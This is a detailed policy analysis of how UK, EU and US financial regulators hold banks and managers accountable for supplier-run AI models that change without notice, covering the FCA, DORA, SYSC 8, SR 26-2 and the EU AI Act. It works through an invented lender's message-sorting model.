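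The lender could move its sorter up the table by having an employee confirm every label, but that would take as long as sorting the messages by hand. Instead, an employee could check one in ten of the roughly 8,600 messages that the model doesn't flag. At a minute each, this would take about 14 hours a month and find about 4 of the 40 vulnerable customers the model normally misses. These checks would help show that people still oversee the system, but they would be slow to detect a change to the model.

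Mills warned that without guidance, opaque systems and model drift (a gradual change in how well a model performs) could leave a gap in accountability. A decision could harm customers, and the regulator might find that nobody was responsible for it in practice, or that the responsible person had no meaningful control over it. He also thought the problem might ease, because future models could be less opaque and better checking tools could help managers take reasonable steps, including for models that other companies run.

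Mills said that firms and individuals remain accountable for outcomes even where they do not directly control parts of how a model behaves, performs and changes. He accepted that this lack of control makes it harder to demonstrate reasonable steps or trace the source of an error. The lender would therefore gain little by proving that the supplier had tightened the filter. It would have to show what it had done to notice the change and limit the harm.

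Mills recommended that the FCA expect firms to monitor their systems in use, continue testing after launch, and detect and respond when a system moves outside its expected range. The law firm Freshfields (2026) described this as a shift from checking a model at deployment towards live monitoring. The practical reason, according to the consultancy Jaywing, is that a supplier can update a model's weights overnight and invalidate the firm's earlier checks. For the lender, these recommendations would mean a weekly regression test, an alert for unlabelled messages, miss-rate limits set in advance, and a named person who can send the messages back to staff.

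Mills also argued for holding individuals responsible because, in a race to adopt AI, a firm might treat fines as a cost of growth, while a manager who could personally lose money or a career has a reason to slow down. The argument is sensible, but it works best for decisions a manager can make, such as the lender's manager refusing to launch a model without a test. The threat of a fine won't help that manager foresee when a filter will change.

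A single firm also cannot see some of the risk. Mills noted that a change in a widely used model could spread quickly through many firms. If 50 lenders like the invented one used the same model and the same update doubled their misses, another 2,000 vulnerable customers a month would end up in the wrong queue, but each lender would see only its own 40. A regulator that collected data from all of them could find the common cause much sooner and compare how quickly each lender noticed the change. If several had noticed within two days, one that took three months would struggle to argue that the change was undetectable.

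Mills made recommendations and left the decisions to the FCA's board and executives. One recommendation was to clarify how senior managers demonstrate reasonable steps when systems adapt and several companies share the decision-making. He wanted expectations to be proportionate to autonomy and risk, so a tool that tidies up letters should require less work from the firm than one that decides who waits.

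### The October examples

Alex Smith, the FCA's head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, had already said in a June blog post that the FCA would publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year, as FOW (2026) reported. At the time, the FCA was talking to firms about governance, model testing, customer outcomes and how to explain a model's decisions.

The examples appeared on 19 October, about ten weeks before the committee's deadline. Latham & Watkins identified three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep important services running. All three apply to the lender's message sorter. In a speech the same day, the FCA said it was building Mills's recommendations into its current work.

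The FCA warned firms about "overreliance" on AI providers (Insurance Post, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). The warning applies to most firms in the Bank of England's survey, 81% of which relied mainly on their suppliers' safety assurances. A manager would have a weak defence in saying that most firms did the same, because the FCA compares the manager with a competent one, not a typical one, and Abarca's mistake was to trust a supplier's assurance without asking for the facts behind it.

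The FCA has called it a "challenge" for firms to assess whether AI that a supplier controls fits their own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*. The lender, for example, might have decided that it could tolerate missing 6% of vulnerable customers, but if its supplier tested only overall accuracy, the lender alone could supply the figure for those customers.

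The FCA can edit the web page that contains the examples, and last did so on 1 December, six weeks after publication. Since the regulators judge a manager by the standards that applied at the time, a firm that relies on an example should save a dated copy, as it would with a supplier's documentation.

### The November page on agentic AI

Agentic AI systems carry out tasks, such as moving money or sending a letter, as well as answering questions. On 24 November the FCA published its expectations for such systems in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The FCA reminded firms that their regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported. It also told firms to communicate transparently, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026).

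The lender's sorter only labels messages, so it is barely agentic. If the same model also sent replies, an unannounced update could do more damage, even with the same number of errors each month. When the sorter puts a bereaved customer in the wrong queue, the customer still reaches a person eventually, and staff have a chance to correct the mistake before a letter goes out. A model that sent replies might misread the message and send a payment demand within seconds.

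The FCA also addressed the November page to technology providers and social media platforms. This may influence suppliers, but most FCA rules bind only firms that carry on regulated financial activities, and selling access to a model is not normally a regulated activity. The government can bring the most important suppliers under direct oversight through a separate regime. The FCA influences ordinary suppliers mostly through customers such as the lender, which may pay only $45 a month.

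### Is the guidance clear enough?

By December the main participants agreed on who was accountable but not on whether managers knew what to do about it.

| Who | View | What it would mean for the lender's manager |
|---|---|---|
| FCA | Existing rules are enough, and examples can help firms to apply them | Choose how often to test, and be ready to defend the choice |
| Treasury Committee | Firms need comprehensive, practical guidance | Have an official account of what to do |
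| Some firms | It is unfair to answer for technology they cannot inspect | Answer for selecting and watching the model, but not for its inner workings |
| Some lawyers | How the regime applies to generative AI is partly untested | Continue to rely on general principles and older cases |

Firms have some reason to complain that a supplier's AI is hard to inspect. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* points out that AI products can be complex systems belonging to other companies, and may not be transparent enough for a firm to demonstrate compliance. Some firms have called it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand. According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts*, the FCA has responded that it is reasonable to expect managers to understand a system they knowingly deploy, and that a lack of understanding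 is no defence.

If the FCA took "understand" to mean explaining why billions of weights turn one letter into "vulnerable" and another into "ordinary", the lender could not use the model at all. Nobody at the lender can explain that, and the supplier's own engineers may not be able to either. But the manager can know how often the model misses vulnerable customers, whether its name is an alias, and what happens when it returns no label, because staff can establish all of this without seeing inside the system. Knowing these things would go a long way towards meeting the FCA's expectation, and the manager would have no good answer to the regulator without them.

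In a harder case, the lender tests every week, but the supplier introduces a fault that affects only messages about one rare illness, and the test set contains no such messages. The manager understands the system as well as an outsider could, and customers are still harmed. The firm may have broken a rule, but blaming the manager would be unreasonable unless there was an earlier reason to test for that illness.

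In November David Rundle of the law firm BCLP argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that AI exposes an accountability gap in senior management. Latham & Watkins advised firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the October examples and prepare evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations, though it also noted that firms have found it hard to apply the existing rules in new situations.

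Firms disagree about how much detail they want. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI* reports that members of the industry group asked for clarity about complex supply chains and unregulated technology providers. Some favoured non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others feared that such examples would become binding in practice.

That fear is reasonable, because a nervous compliance officer might copy a number from a published example even if it doesn't suit the firm. Suppose the FCA published an example of a lender that tests 550 labelled messages a week. This might suit a firm with 10,000 messages a month, but preparing such a set takes about 37 hours of staff time, and a firm of five advisers with 50 messages a month would do better to read them all. The example would be more useful if the FCA explained that the lender tested often and sent unlabelled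 messages to staff because the supplier would not promise notice of filter changes and mistakes would harm people in difficulty. The small firm could then apply the same reasoning and decide to read every message.

The FCA has also left firms to decide which manager is responsible for AI. According to Foot Anstey, it had consulted on whether to create a specific responsibility for AI, add AI to managers' existing statements of responsibilities, or issue guidance on reasonable steps. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the absence of a prescribed responsibility among the most acute uncertainties for firms. A single AI manager might not be an improvement, because that person would answer for models in lending, complaints and marketing without running any of those departments. But the lender still needs to write down who is responsible for the sorter. Otherwise the technology manager and customer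 service may each assume that the other is checking the labels.

The critics are right that a manager cannot work out from the FCA's general principles how often to test or how quickly to act. Their case is weaker if they mean that a manager could reasonably do nothing, because by the end of November 2026 Mills had publicly raised the problem of changing models and recommended continued testing after launch, and the FCA had warned about relying too much on suppliers. A manager at the lender could still dispute whether weekly testing was necessary, but would find it much harder to justify having no test.

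### How much the examples would count in an enforcement case

In an enforcement case, the October examples would matter only as evidence, because they are not rules. An example of poor practice should carry more weight than one of good practice. The PRA accepted in Abarca's case that there is a range of reasonable responses, and a manager can fall short of good practice and still be within it. A manager would find it much harder to defend conduct that the regulator had publicly described as poor, unless the firm's circumstances were clearly different.

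The FCA took some of its examples from its supervision of firms and others from its AI testing schemes, such as the Supercharged Sandbox. That scheme had 23 firms, chosen from 132 applicants, when Mills spoke in January. Firms in such schemes are selected, enthusiastic and helped by the regulator, so what they did is weak evidence of what a competent manager at an ordinary lender would have done alone.

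The examples can also protect a manager. The FCA has promised not to act against behaviour that it considers in line with its guidance or with other material it publishes in support of its Handbook, which probably includes the October page. More detailed examples would give more protection. A manager who tested the model after every change notice and at least once a month could point to an example that described doing so. But if the example recommended only "appropriate monitoring", the manager and the FCA could still disagree about whether monthly testing was appropriate.

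Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported lawyers' warnings that the FCA would step up supervision and enforcement over failings it had detected at more than 200 firms. The lender is more likely to face a supervisor's request for its test results first than an investigation of its manager.

Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) expected enforcement to arise from breaches of existing obligations, such as failures of governance and oversight. Any notice about the lender might therefore concern late handling of complaints or poor treatment of vulnerable customers, and mention the model only as part of the explanation. A search for precedents should cover those subjects as well as "artificial intelligence".

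Addleshaw Goddard describes parts of the regime's application to generative AI as untested, and decisions may be slow. The PRA fined Abarca five years after TSB's systems failed. At that pace, if a model change hurt customers in autumn 2026, the regulator would publish its decision about a manager in 2031. The lender might have replaced the model a dozen times by then.

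## Supplier rules for banks in the EU, the UK and the US

Under the FCA's general principles, each manager decides how closely to watch a supplier. Banks must also follow specific rules on suppliers, some of which list the clauses a contract must contain.

Suppose the invented lender takes deposits, which makes it a bank, and has one sister bank in Ireland and another in the United States. Each bank sorts 10,000 messages a month with the same model, which it buys through the supplier's API under the same contract. The supplier then changes the model without notice. The Irish bank has the most detailed law to apply. The American bank's supervisors have published guidance on models, but that guidance excludes the kind the bank uses.

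### When EU law covers a model subscription

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other EU financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to be able to withstand, respond to and recover from disruption involving information and communication technology (ICT), according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*.

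A model subscription almost certainly falls within DORA. The definition of ICT services in *Article 30 Key contractual provisions*, Springlex's annotated copy of the law, covers "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" to users "on an ongoing basis". The price makes no difference, so a $45-a-month contract counts. If the Irish bank instead downloaded a model's published weights and ran them on its own computers, it might have no supplier under this definition, because nobody would be providing an ongoing service.

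The strictest duties apply only if the service supports a "critical or important function". A function qualifies if its disruption would materially impair the bank's finances or the soundness or continuity of its services. It also qualifies if its "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would materially impair the bank's compliance with financial services law.

The message sorter is a borderline case. If it stopped, staff could sort the messages instead, so disruption alone would probably not make the function important. A defect is more worrying because it could delay complaints and leave vulnerable customers neglected for months before anyone noticed. The bank could reasonably classify the function either way, as long as it recorded its reasons. The rest of this discussion assumes that the Irish bank treats it as important, because the clause about notice is compulsory only then.

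### What the contract must contain

Under Article 30, every ICT contract needs a description of the service levels, termination rights, and a promise of help with incidents, either free or at a price set in advance. For an important function, the bank must also obtain:

- precise performance targets, both quantitative and qualitative
- notice periods and reporting duties for the supplier
- business contingency plans that the supplier has tested
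- rights to monitor, inspect and audit the supplier
- a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere

The whole contract must be in one written document, on paper or in a durable format that both sides can download. A notice period that appears only on a web page the supplier can edit does not fit this requirement well.

These duties fall on the bank, not the supplier, so a bank that signs a contract without the clauses breaches Article 30 even if the supplier refused to include them. An AI supplier's standard online terms are therefore a poor choice for an important function. The Irish bank could instead buy the same model through a large cloud company that offers special terms for financial customers.

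In that arrangement the model's developer becomes a subcontractor. The Commission's standard on subcontracting, which Springlex (2025) reproduces, covers subcontractors whose disruption would impair "the security or continuity of the service". The sorter would stop working without its model, so the developer should count as one of these subcontractors.

### Approving a change after it has happened

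Under Article 9 of DORA, a bank also needs procedures to ensure that its staff record, test, assess and approve all changes to its own ICT systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the details. The procedures must cover "all changes to software, hardware, firmware components, systems, or security parameters" (Springlex, *Article 17 ICT change management*, 2024). The people who approve a change must be independent of those who request it or carry it out.

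These duties clearly apply when the Irish bank rewrites its instructions to the model or selects a new version. It is less clear how they apply to a change on the supplier's computers. The word "all" is broad, and the article contains no exception for changes that someone else makes. But a bank can't test a change in advance without knowing about it, and a law that required such testing would in effect ban most rented software.

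The same article requires banks to have procedures for emergency changes, including a way to document, reassess and approve them after they have gone live. A silent update leaves the bank in much the same position, even though it is not an emergency for the supplier. When the bank discovers the change, it can record the date, rerun its 550 test messages, and have someone other than the system's owner decide whether to keep using the model. It also needs a fallback, in this case people reading the messages.

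Under these rules, an alias is harder to defend than a pinned version. For example, a supervisor could ask who at the bank approved each model that OpenAI put behind "chat-latest". If the supplier chose them, the bank has let it make a decision that DORA requires the bank to control. With a pinned version, someone at the bank at least has to request the next one.

### Does a different answer count as a development?

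Article 30(3)(b) is the most important clause for a silent update. It requires the supplier to notify the bank of "any development that might have a material impact" on the supplier's "ability to effectively provide the ICT services" that support important functions "in line with agreed service levels" (Springlex, *Article 30 Key contractual provisions*, 2022).

The clause plainly applies if a fire destroys the supplier's data centre. If the model still answers every request within a second but now misses 8% of vulnerable customers instead of 4%, whether the supplier has to report the change depends on how one reads "ability", "effectively" and "agreed service levels".

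On a narrow reading, the clause is about the supplier's capacity to deliver, meaning its money, staff, computers and security. A supplier that replaces one working model with another has lost none of these. The agreed service levels in a standard contract usually measure availability and perhaps response speed, and the new model meets them. The recitals, which explain each article's purpose, give this reading some support. Recital 72 describes these clauses as keeping banks in control of developments that "may impair their ICT security", and a worse label is not a security problem in the ordinary sense.

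A practical argument also supports the narrow reading. Under a broad one, a supplier that does not know what each customer uses the model for would have to report nearly everything.

The word "effectively" supports the broad reading, because it would add nothing if the service only had to run. Article 30(3)(a) also requires "precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets", so the drafters expected service levels to cover quality as well as availability. Recital 68 lists "stability, functionality, availability and security" as the features a bank depends on, and a sorter that runs but misses twice as many people has a functionality problem. The definition of an important function lists defective performance as a separate danger. The clause also covers developments that "might" have an impact, so the supplier must tell the bank even if it is not sure of the harm.

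| What happens at the supplier | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A fire stops the service for two days | Notify | Notify |
| The supplier is running out of money | Notify | Notify |
| An alias moves to a model that misses 8% instead of 4% | No notice | Notify, if quality is part of the agreed service |
| A tighter filter returns errors for 40 messages a month | Probably no notice | Notify, if those messages are part of the agreed service |
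| New chips produce the same answers faster | No notice | No notice |

The filter is the hardest case for the narrow reading. With 40 errors in 10,000 messages, 99.6% of requests succeed, which would breach a promise of 99.9% if every error counted. But a supplier would probably argue that the filter is working as intended when it blocks a message, and count only its own server failures.

The broad reading seems better where the contract includes a quality target. Without one, the narrow reading is likely to prevail, because the bank would struggle to argue that the supplier should have reported a fall below a standard they never agreed. The bank may then have a second problem, because Article 30(3)(a) required it to agree a target.

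A workable target for the Irish bank might be that the model misses no more than 33 (6%) of 550 agreed test messages from vulnerable customers. On fresh messages, a model with a true miss rate of 4% would fail this test about 1% of the time, while one with a rate of 8% would fail about 95% of the time. The maker of a complaints-handling package is more likely to accept such a target than the supplier of a general-purpose model.

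The bank can also use a clause that lists the changes requiring notice, whatever effect the supplier expects them to have. This saves the bank from having to prove that the supplier should have foreseen the harm, and saves the supplier from guessing how an update might affect a business it cannot see.

Another part of DORA, Article 28, helps the bank even on the narrow reading. It requires the contract to let the bank leave if its monitoring reveals circumstances "capable of altering the performance" of the function, including material changes to the arrangement. A doubled miss rate fits this wording more easily. But the bank must discover the change itself before it can use this right, so the test messages matter even if it has a good contract.

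### Four sets of rules in the UK

The UK has no single equivalent of DORA, so the lender has to look at the outsourcing rules in SYSC 8, a chapter of the FCA's Handbook, and at two supervisory statements on what the PRA expects of banks. SS2/21 (2021) covers outsourcing and other suppliers, and SS1/23 (2023) covers the risks of using models. From 18 March 2027 the lender must also report its most important supplier arrangements, under the FCA's *Notification of Third Party Arrangements and Operational Incident Reporting Instrument 2026* (2026).

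| Rules | What they cover | Does the message sorter fall within them? |
|---|---|---|
| SYSC 8 | Outsourcing, with stricter conditions for critical or important functions | Yes as outsourcing, because staff would otherwise sort the messages |
| SS2/21 | Banks' outsourcing and their other supplier arrangements | Yes, with controls in proportion to its importance |
| SS1/23 | Models at banks that may use their own models to calculate capital | Only if the lender has that permission |
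| Reporting rules from March 2027 | Material arrangements with suppliers, at banks and some other firms | Only if a failure could do very serious harm |

Outsourcing means having a supplier carry out a process, service or activity that the firm would otherwise carry out itself. The sorter counts as outsourcing because the lender's staff could do the same work. A model that did something the lender would never have paid people to do, such as scoring the mood of every message, might not be outsourcing. It would still be a supplier arrangement, and in SS2/21 the PRA expects a bank to control an important supplier arrangement about as tightly as outsourcing that carries the same risk.

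When a firm relies on a supplier for a critical function, SYSC 8 requires it to take "reasonable steps to avoid undue additional operational risk". The chapter does not count buying standardised services, such as price feeds, as a critical or important function. The lender would have a weak argument for treating its model as a standardised service. Anyone can rent the model at a published price, but the lender's own instructions turn it into a system that decides which customers wait, which a price feed does not do.

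Under SYSC 8, a supplier of critical or important outsourcing must disclose "any development that may have a material impact" on its ability to carry out the outsourced functions effectively and in compliance with the law. This resembles the DORA condition but does not refer to agreed service levels, which makes the broad reading easier to defend. The outsourced function is sorting messages. If the model misses twice as many vulnerable customers, the supplier is arguably not carrying out that function effectively, even if the contract contains little or nothing about quality. The word "ability" still leaves room for the narrow reading.

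The TSB case showed that good contract wording is not enough without good oversight. SYSC 8 also requires the firm to have ways of assessing the supplier's performance and to act if the work appears ineffective. The lender can do both without notice from the supplier.

The PRA's SS1/23 is the rule that applies most directly to an unannounced model change, although it covers mainly large banks. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative output, so it covers a system that labels customers "vulnerable" as well as one that produces credit scores. A bank that uses a supplier's model should check that the model was validated to the same standard as the bank's own models, and should monitor its performance using the bank's own results. The lender should therefore measure how often the model misses vulnerable customers among its own customers, rather than rely on the supplier's average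 score.

The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, published in May 2023, does not apply to a smaller bank without permission to use its own models to calculate capital requirements. The bank's manager should still read it, because it is evidence of what competent banks knew about suppliers' models by that date.

### The reporting duty from March 2027

Under the new FCA rules, a bank must notify the regulator when "entering into, or significantly changing" a material third party arrangement. Unlike outsourcing, a third party arrangement can involve services that the firm would never have provided itself, so the term easily covers a model subscription. Whether the subscription is material is harder to decide. It is material only if a disruption or "failure in the performance" of the service could cause intolerable harm to clients, threaten the financial system, or cast serious doubt on the firm's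 ability to meet its main obligations.

The lender's sorter probably doesn't meet the test, because staff can take over the sorting and most customers it misses still reach a person. The same model would be more likely to meet it if it answered customers directly or decided who got a loan. The test depends on the harm a failure could do, so a bank shouldn't leave a system off its list just because it costs little.

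A silent update probably wouldn't trigger the duty to notify the FCA. The rule covers firms that change an arrangement, and the FCA expects notice before the firm commits itself. With a silent update, the supplier makes the change, and the firm can't give notice beforehand because it doesn't know about it. If Google announced that it would send the lender's requests to a newer model, and the lender agreed to continue, the case for notifying would be stronger, provided the difference was significant.

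The same instrument has a separate rule on incidents, which could apply to a silent update. An operational incident includes an event that disrupts a service to customers. Every firm must report an incident that it reasonably believes poses a risk of "intolerable levels of harm to consumers from which consumers cannot easily recover", or a threat to the firm or the market. The FCA expects the report within 24 hours of the firm deciding that the incident is that serious, not of the supplier's change. A few extra days' wait for forty bereaved customers might not meet this threshold, but forty customers losing their homes because nobody read their letters might well meet it.

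Banks must also keep a register of their material arrangements and submit it every year. It includes each contract's annual value, both sides' notice periods, the dates and results of the latest risk assessment and audit, and whether a senior manager has approved the arrangement. The record of approval could matter in an enforcement case because it may show who accepted the terms. The register has no field for a model's version or the date the bank last tested the model's answers, so a bank could complete it correctly without knowing which model it was using.

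### American guidance that leaves out generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

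Its advice on suppliers' models would suit the American bank well. The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but say the principles still apply. A bank should learn what it can about the model's design and performance, and keep checking whether it is accurate, reliable and "fit for purpose". How often it validates a model should depend partly on how often the model changes. A bank that followed this advice would already be running regular tests when a silent update arrived.

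In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore does not apply if the American bank uses a large language model, which generates its label as text. It would apply if the bank used an older kind of classifier that gave each message a probability of coming from a vulnerable customer. The bank would have detailed advice only for the system that is easier to test, even though both would do the same job for the same people.

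The agencies had a reason to exclude generative models: guidance describing them in April 2026 might have been out of date by the autumn, and examiners might have pressed banks to carry out checks that made sense only for credit-scoring formulas. The agencies also told banks to use their existing risk management to choose controls for any system outside the guidance. The footnote therefore doesn't excuse the American bank from acting, but the bank has to work out for itself what to do.

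SR 26-2 is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. The agencies state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Such criticism is how an examiner formally tells a bank to fix something. Under another footnote, supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank should escape criticism for merely lacking a tidy list of its models, but might face it for using a model for months after its own staff had reported serious errors.

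Some politicians want stricter supervision. In September 2026, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI endangers the financial system. They wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

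### The American rules on suppliers in general

In June 2023, the same three agencies published broader guidance on suppliers, the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which partly fills the gap in SR 26-2. It covers any business arrangement between a bank and another company, with no exception for AI, so it applies to the American bank's subscription whatever kind of model the supplier runs. The agencies advise banks to plan the relationship, investigate the supplier, negotiate the contract, monitor performance and prepare for the relationship to end, with more care where the activity is critical.

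They also suggest a clause requiring the supplier to report significant strategic or operational changes, such as mergers, new subcontractors and the departure of key staff. These are mostly changes to the supplier's business, which fits the narrow reading of the European clause. Replacing the model is an operational change in the ordinary sense, but a supplier could point out that the examples include nothing like it. Like the Irish bank, the American bank should name model changes explicitly in its contract.

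The guidance suggests contract terms but does not require banks to obtain them. If a supplier refuses, an American bank can still sign, provided it understands the risk and manages it some other way. For a small bank with little bargaining power, this may be more realistic than DORA's compulsory clauses. But it also weakens the bank's negotiating position, because a supplier is more likely to accept a clause when it knows the bank can't legally buy without it.

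In June 2024, the US Treasury issued a request for information asking the industry about AI, including the risks of relying on outside suppliers. It published a report on the answers that December. Neither document created a duty to give notice of changes.

### Supervising the suppliers themselves

The EU and the UK can now supervise some suppliers directly, as well as the banks that use them. By early December 2026, neither had designated a specialist AI developer.

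In the EU, the three financial supervisory authorities designated 19 critical ICT providers on 18 November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes the list as a mix of cloud companies, data centre operators, telecommunications firms and financial technology specialists. A lead overseer can demand information from the providers, inspect them and make recommendations. The authorities planned to begin this oversight in 2026 with about 30 supervisors, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

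At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who jointly directs the oversight, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026). There is no timetable. A company can apply for designation itself, and one that wants to sell to banks might see some commercial advantage in doing so.

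The UK Treasury designated Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as its first "critical third parties" on 13 July 2026. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Treasury Committee had recommended earlier in 2026 that the government designate AI providers as well as cloud companies (Financial Institutions News, 2026, *Government announces first critical third party designations*).

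Some companies, such as Google, are both AI and cloud companies. A lender that buys access to Claude through Amazon is using a designated company, unlike one that buys it directly from Anthropic. This may matter less than it seems, because UK oversight covers only services that matter to the financial system as a whole, and providing access to a model may not be one of them.

The UK test for designation is also more likely to cover suppliers whose failure would be sudden and visible. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, a failure or disruption must be able to threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. If one update caused fifty lenders to miss 2,000 more vulnerable customers a month, those people would suffer, but the financial system would carry on. A shared model that approved loans or looked for fraud would come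 closer to meeting the test. In November 2026 the European Central Bank published research warning that banks using the same AI technology could be exposed to shared risks even when they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

In 2025 the FCA wrote that the regime for designated suppliers could cover the "systemic use of a common AI model", with data bias and model robustness as examples, according to Pinsent Masons' *FCA: AI providers could face UK financial services regulation*. Robustness concerns the quality of answers more than whether the service is running, so if the Treasury designated an AI developer, the regulators could ask how it tests an update before release and how it tells the banks that use the model about it.

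Designation would not relieve the lender of its own duties. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that the regime does not replace the outsourcing rules, and that firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failures. The same is true under DORA. A supplier's designation is also weak evidence about one bank's system, because an overseer that inspects Microsoft's data centres will not have run the lender's 550 messages.

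## The EU AI Act and product liability law on changes after sale

Bank supervisors look mainly at the firm that uses a model, whereas the EU's AI Act regulates the AI system itself and has rules for changing a system after selling it. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. Fewer fall on the deployer, the firm that uses the system.

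The Act applies to deployers based in the EU and to providers that sell there from anywhere, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It also applies to firms elsewhere if people use a system's output in the EU. The Act therefore covers the UK lender's sister bank in Ireland, but not the lender itself if all its customers are in the UK. Suppose the Irish bank uses the message sorter and also buys a package that scores loan applicants from their payslips and bank statements. A software company built the package on another company's general-purpose model. The package handles 1,000 applicants a month and misreads the income of 40 of them (4%).

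### High-risk systems and the new dates

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include safety components of some regulated products, and systems for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and assessing people's creditworthiness. The loan package is therefore high-risk. The sorter probably isn't, because the annex includes systems that rank emergency calls but nothing similar to sorting a bank's post.

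The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help with borderline cases. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the bank should write down why it thinks the sorter is not high-risk.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses.

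The amendment rewrote parts of Article 25, which covers what companies in the supply chain owe each other. Breaking those parts can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The amendment did not change the deployer's duties in Article 26, the definition of a substantial modification, the rule on reassessment in Article 43(4), or the documentation duties of model suppliers in Article 53.

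A change to a model can also bring an older system under the Act. If the loan package is on sale before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to its maker and users only once its design changes significantly after that date. Suppose that in March 2028 the model's developer starts sending the package's requests to a newer model. If that counts as a significant design change, the bank's duties begin that day, and the bank may not know about the switch. The maker can't delay the switch for long, because suppliers retire old models.

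### What the deployer will have to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the bank. The bank must use the loan package according to the maker's instructions, monitor how it works, and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the bank has reason to think that using the package as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the maker and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the package. It must report a serious incident immediately.

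Suppose a change to the model doubles the number of incomes it misreads, from 40 a month to 80. If most of the extra errors affect women returning from maternity leave, the bank has good reason to suspect discrimination, and should suspend the package and report it. If the errors fall evenly on everyone, the case is less clear. The bank can tell which has happened only if its test set records who the applicants are.

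A financial institution meets the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, so the Irish bank does not need a second monitoring system. The wording covers only "the monitoring obligation", so the duties to report a risk and suspend the system appear to remain. A bank that broke its governance rules by never testing the package presumably could not rely on this rule.

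Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them. Financial institutions keep them with their other regulatory records. If a package runs on the maker's computers, the maker may hold most of the logs, so the contract should give the bank a right to copies. Six months is short for a lender, because a refused applicant may complain a year later.

| AI Act duty for the Irish bank | Message sorter, probably not high-risk | Loan package, high-risk |
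|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI | Yes, already | Yes, already |
| Follow the maker's instructions | No | From December 2027 |
| Assign competent people to oversee it | No | From December 2027 |
| Monitor it | No | From December 2027, through bank governance rules |
| Report risks and suspend use | No | From December 2027 |
| Keep logs | No | From December 2027 |
| Tell people that AI is involved | No, while it only sorts messages | From December 2027, if it helps to decide about them |
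| Assess the effect on fundamental rights | No | From December 2027, with updates when the facts change |

The AI Act therefore adds very little for the sorter. The amendment weakened even the duty to train staff, so firms must take measures that support AI literacy but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. If the sorter began to answer customers, its provider would have to make sure they knew they were dealing with a machine, a duty that has applied since 2 August 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. The AI Act barely covers an update that sends forty more bereaved people to the wrong queue, though the Digital Operational Resilience Act and the bank's other rules still apply.

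### When a change makes a new system

A change to a system already on sale or in use is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires the provider to assess the system again after such a change. For credit scoring, the provider does this without an outside inspector.

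The maker of the loan package has to state the package's accuracy in the instructions. If they say it misreads 4% of incomes and a new model misreads 8%, the instructions are wrong, and the change has probably affected compliance. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, discusses a similar case in which the vendor of a recruitment system replaces the underlying model and the system's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on whether the vendor's original assessment anticipated such an update.

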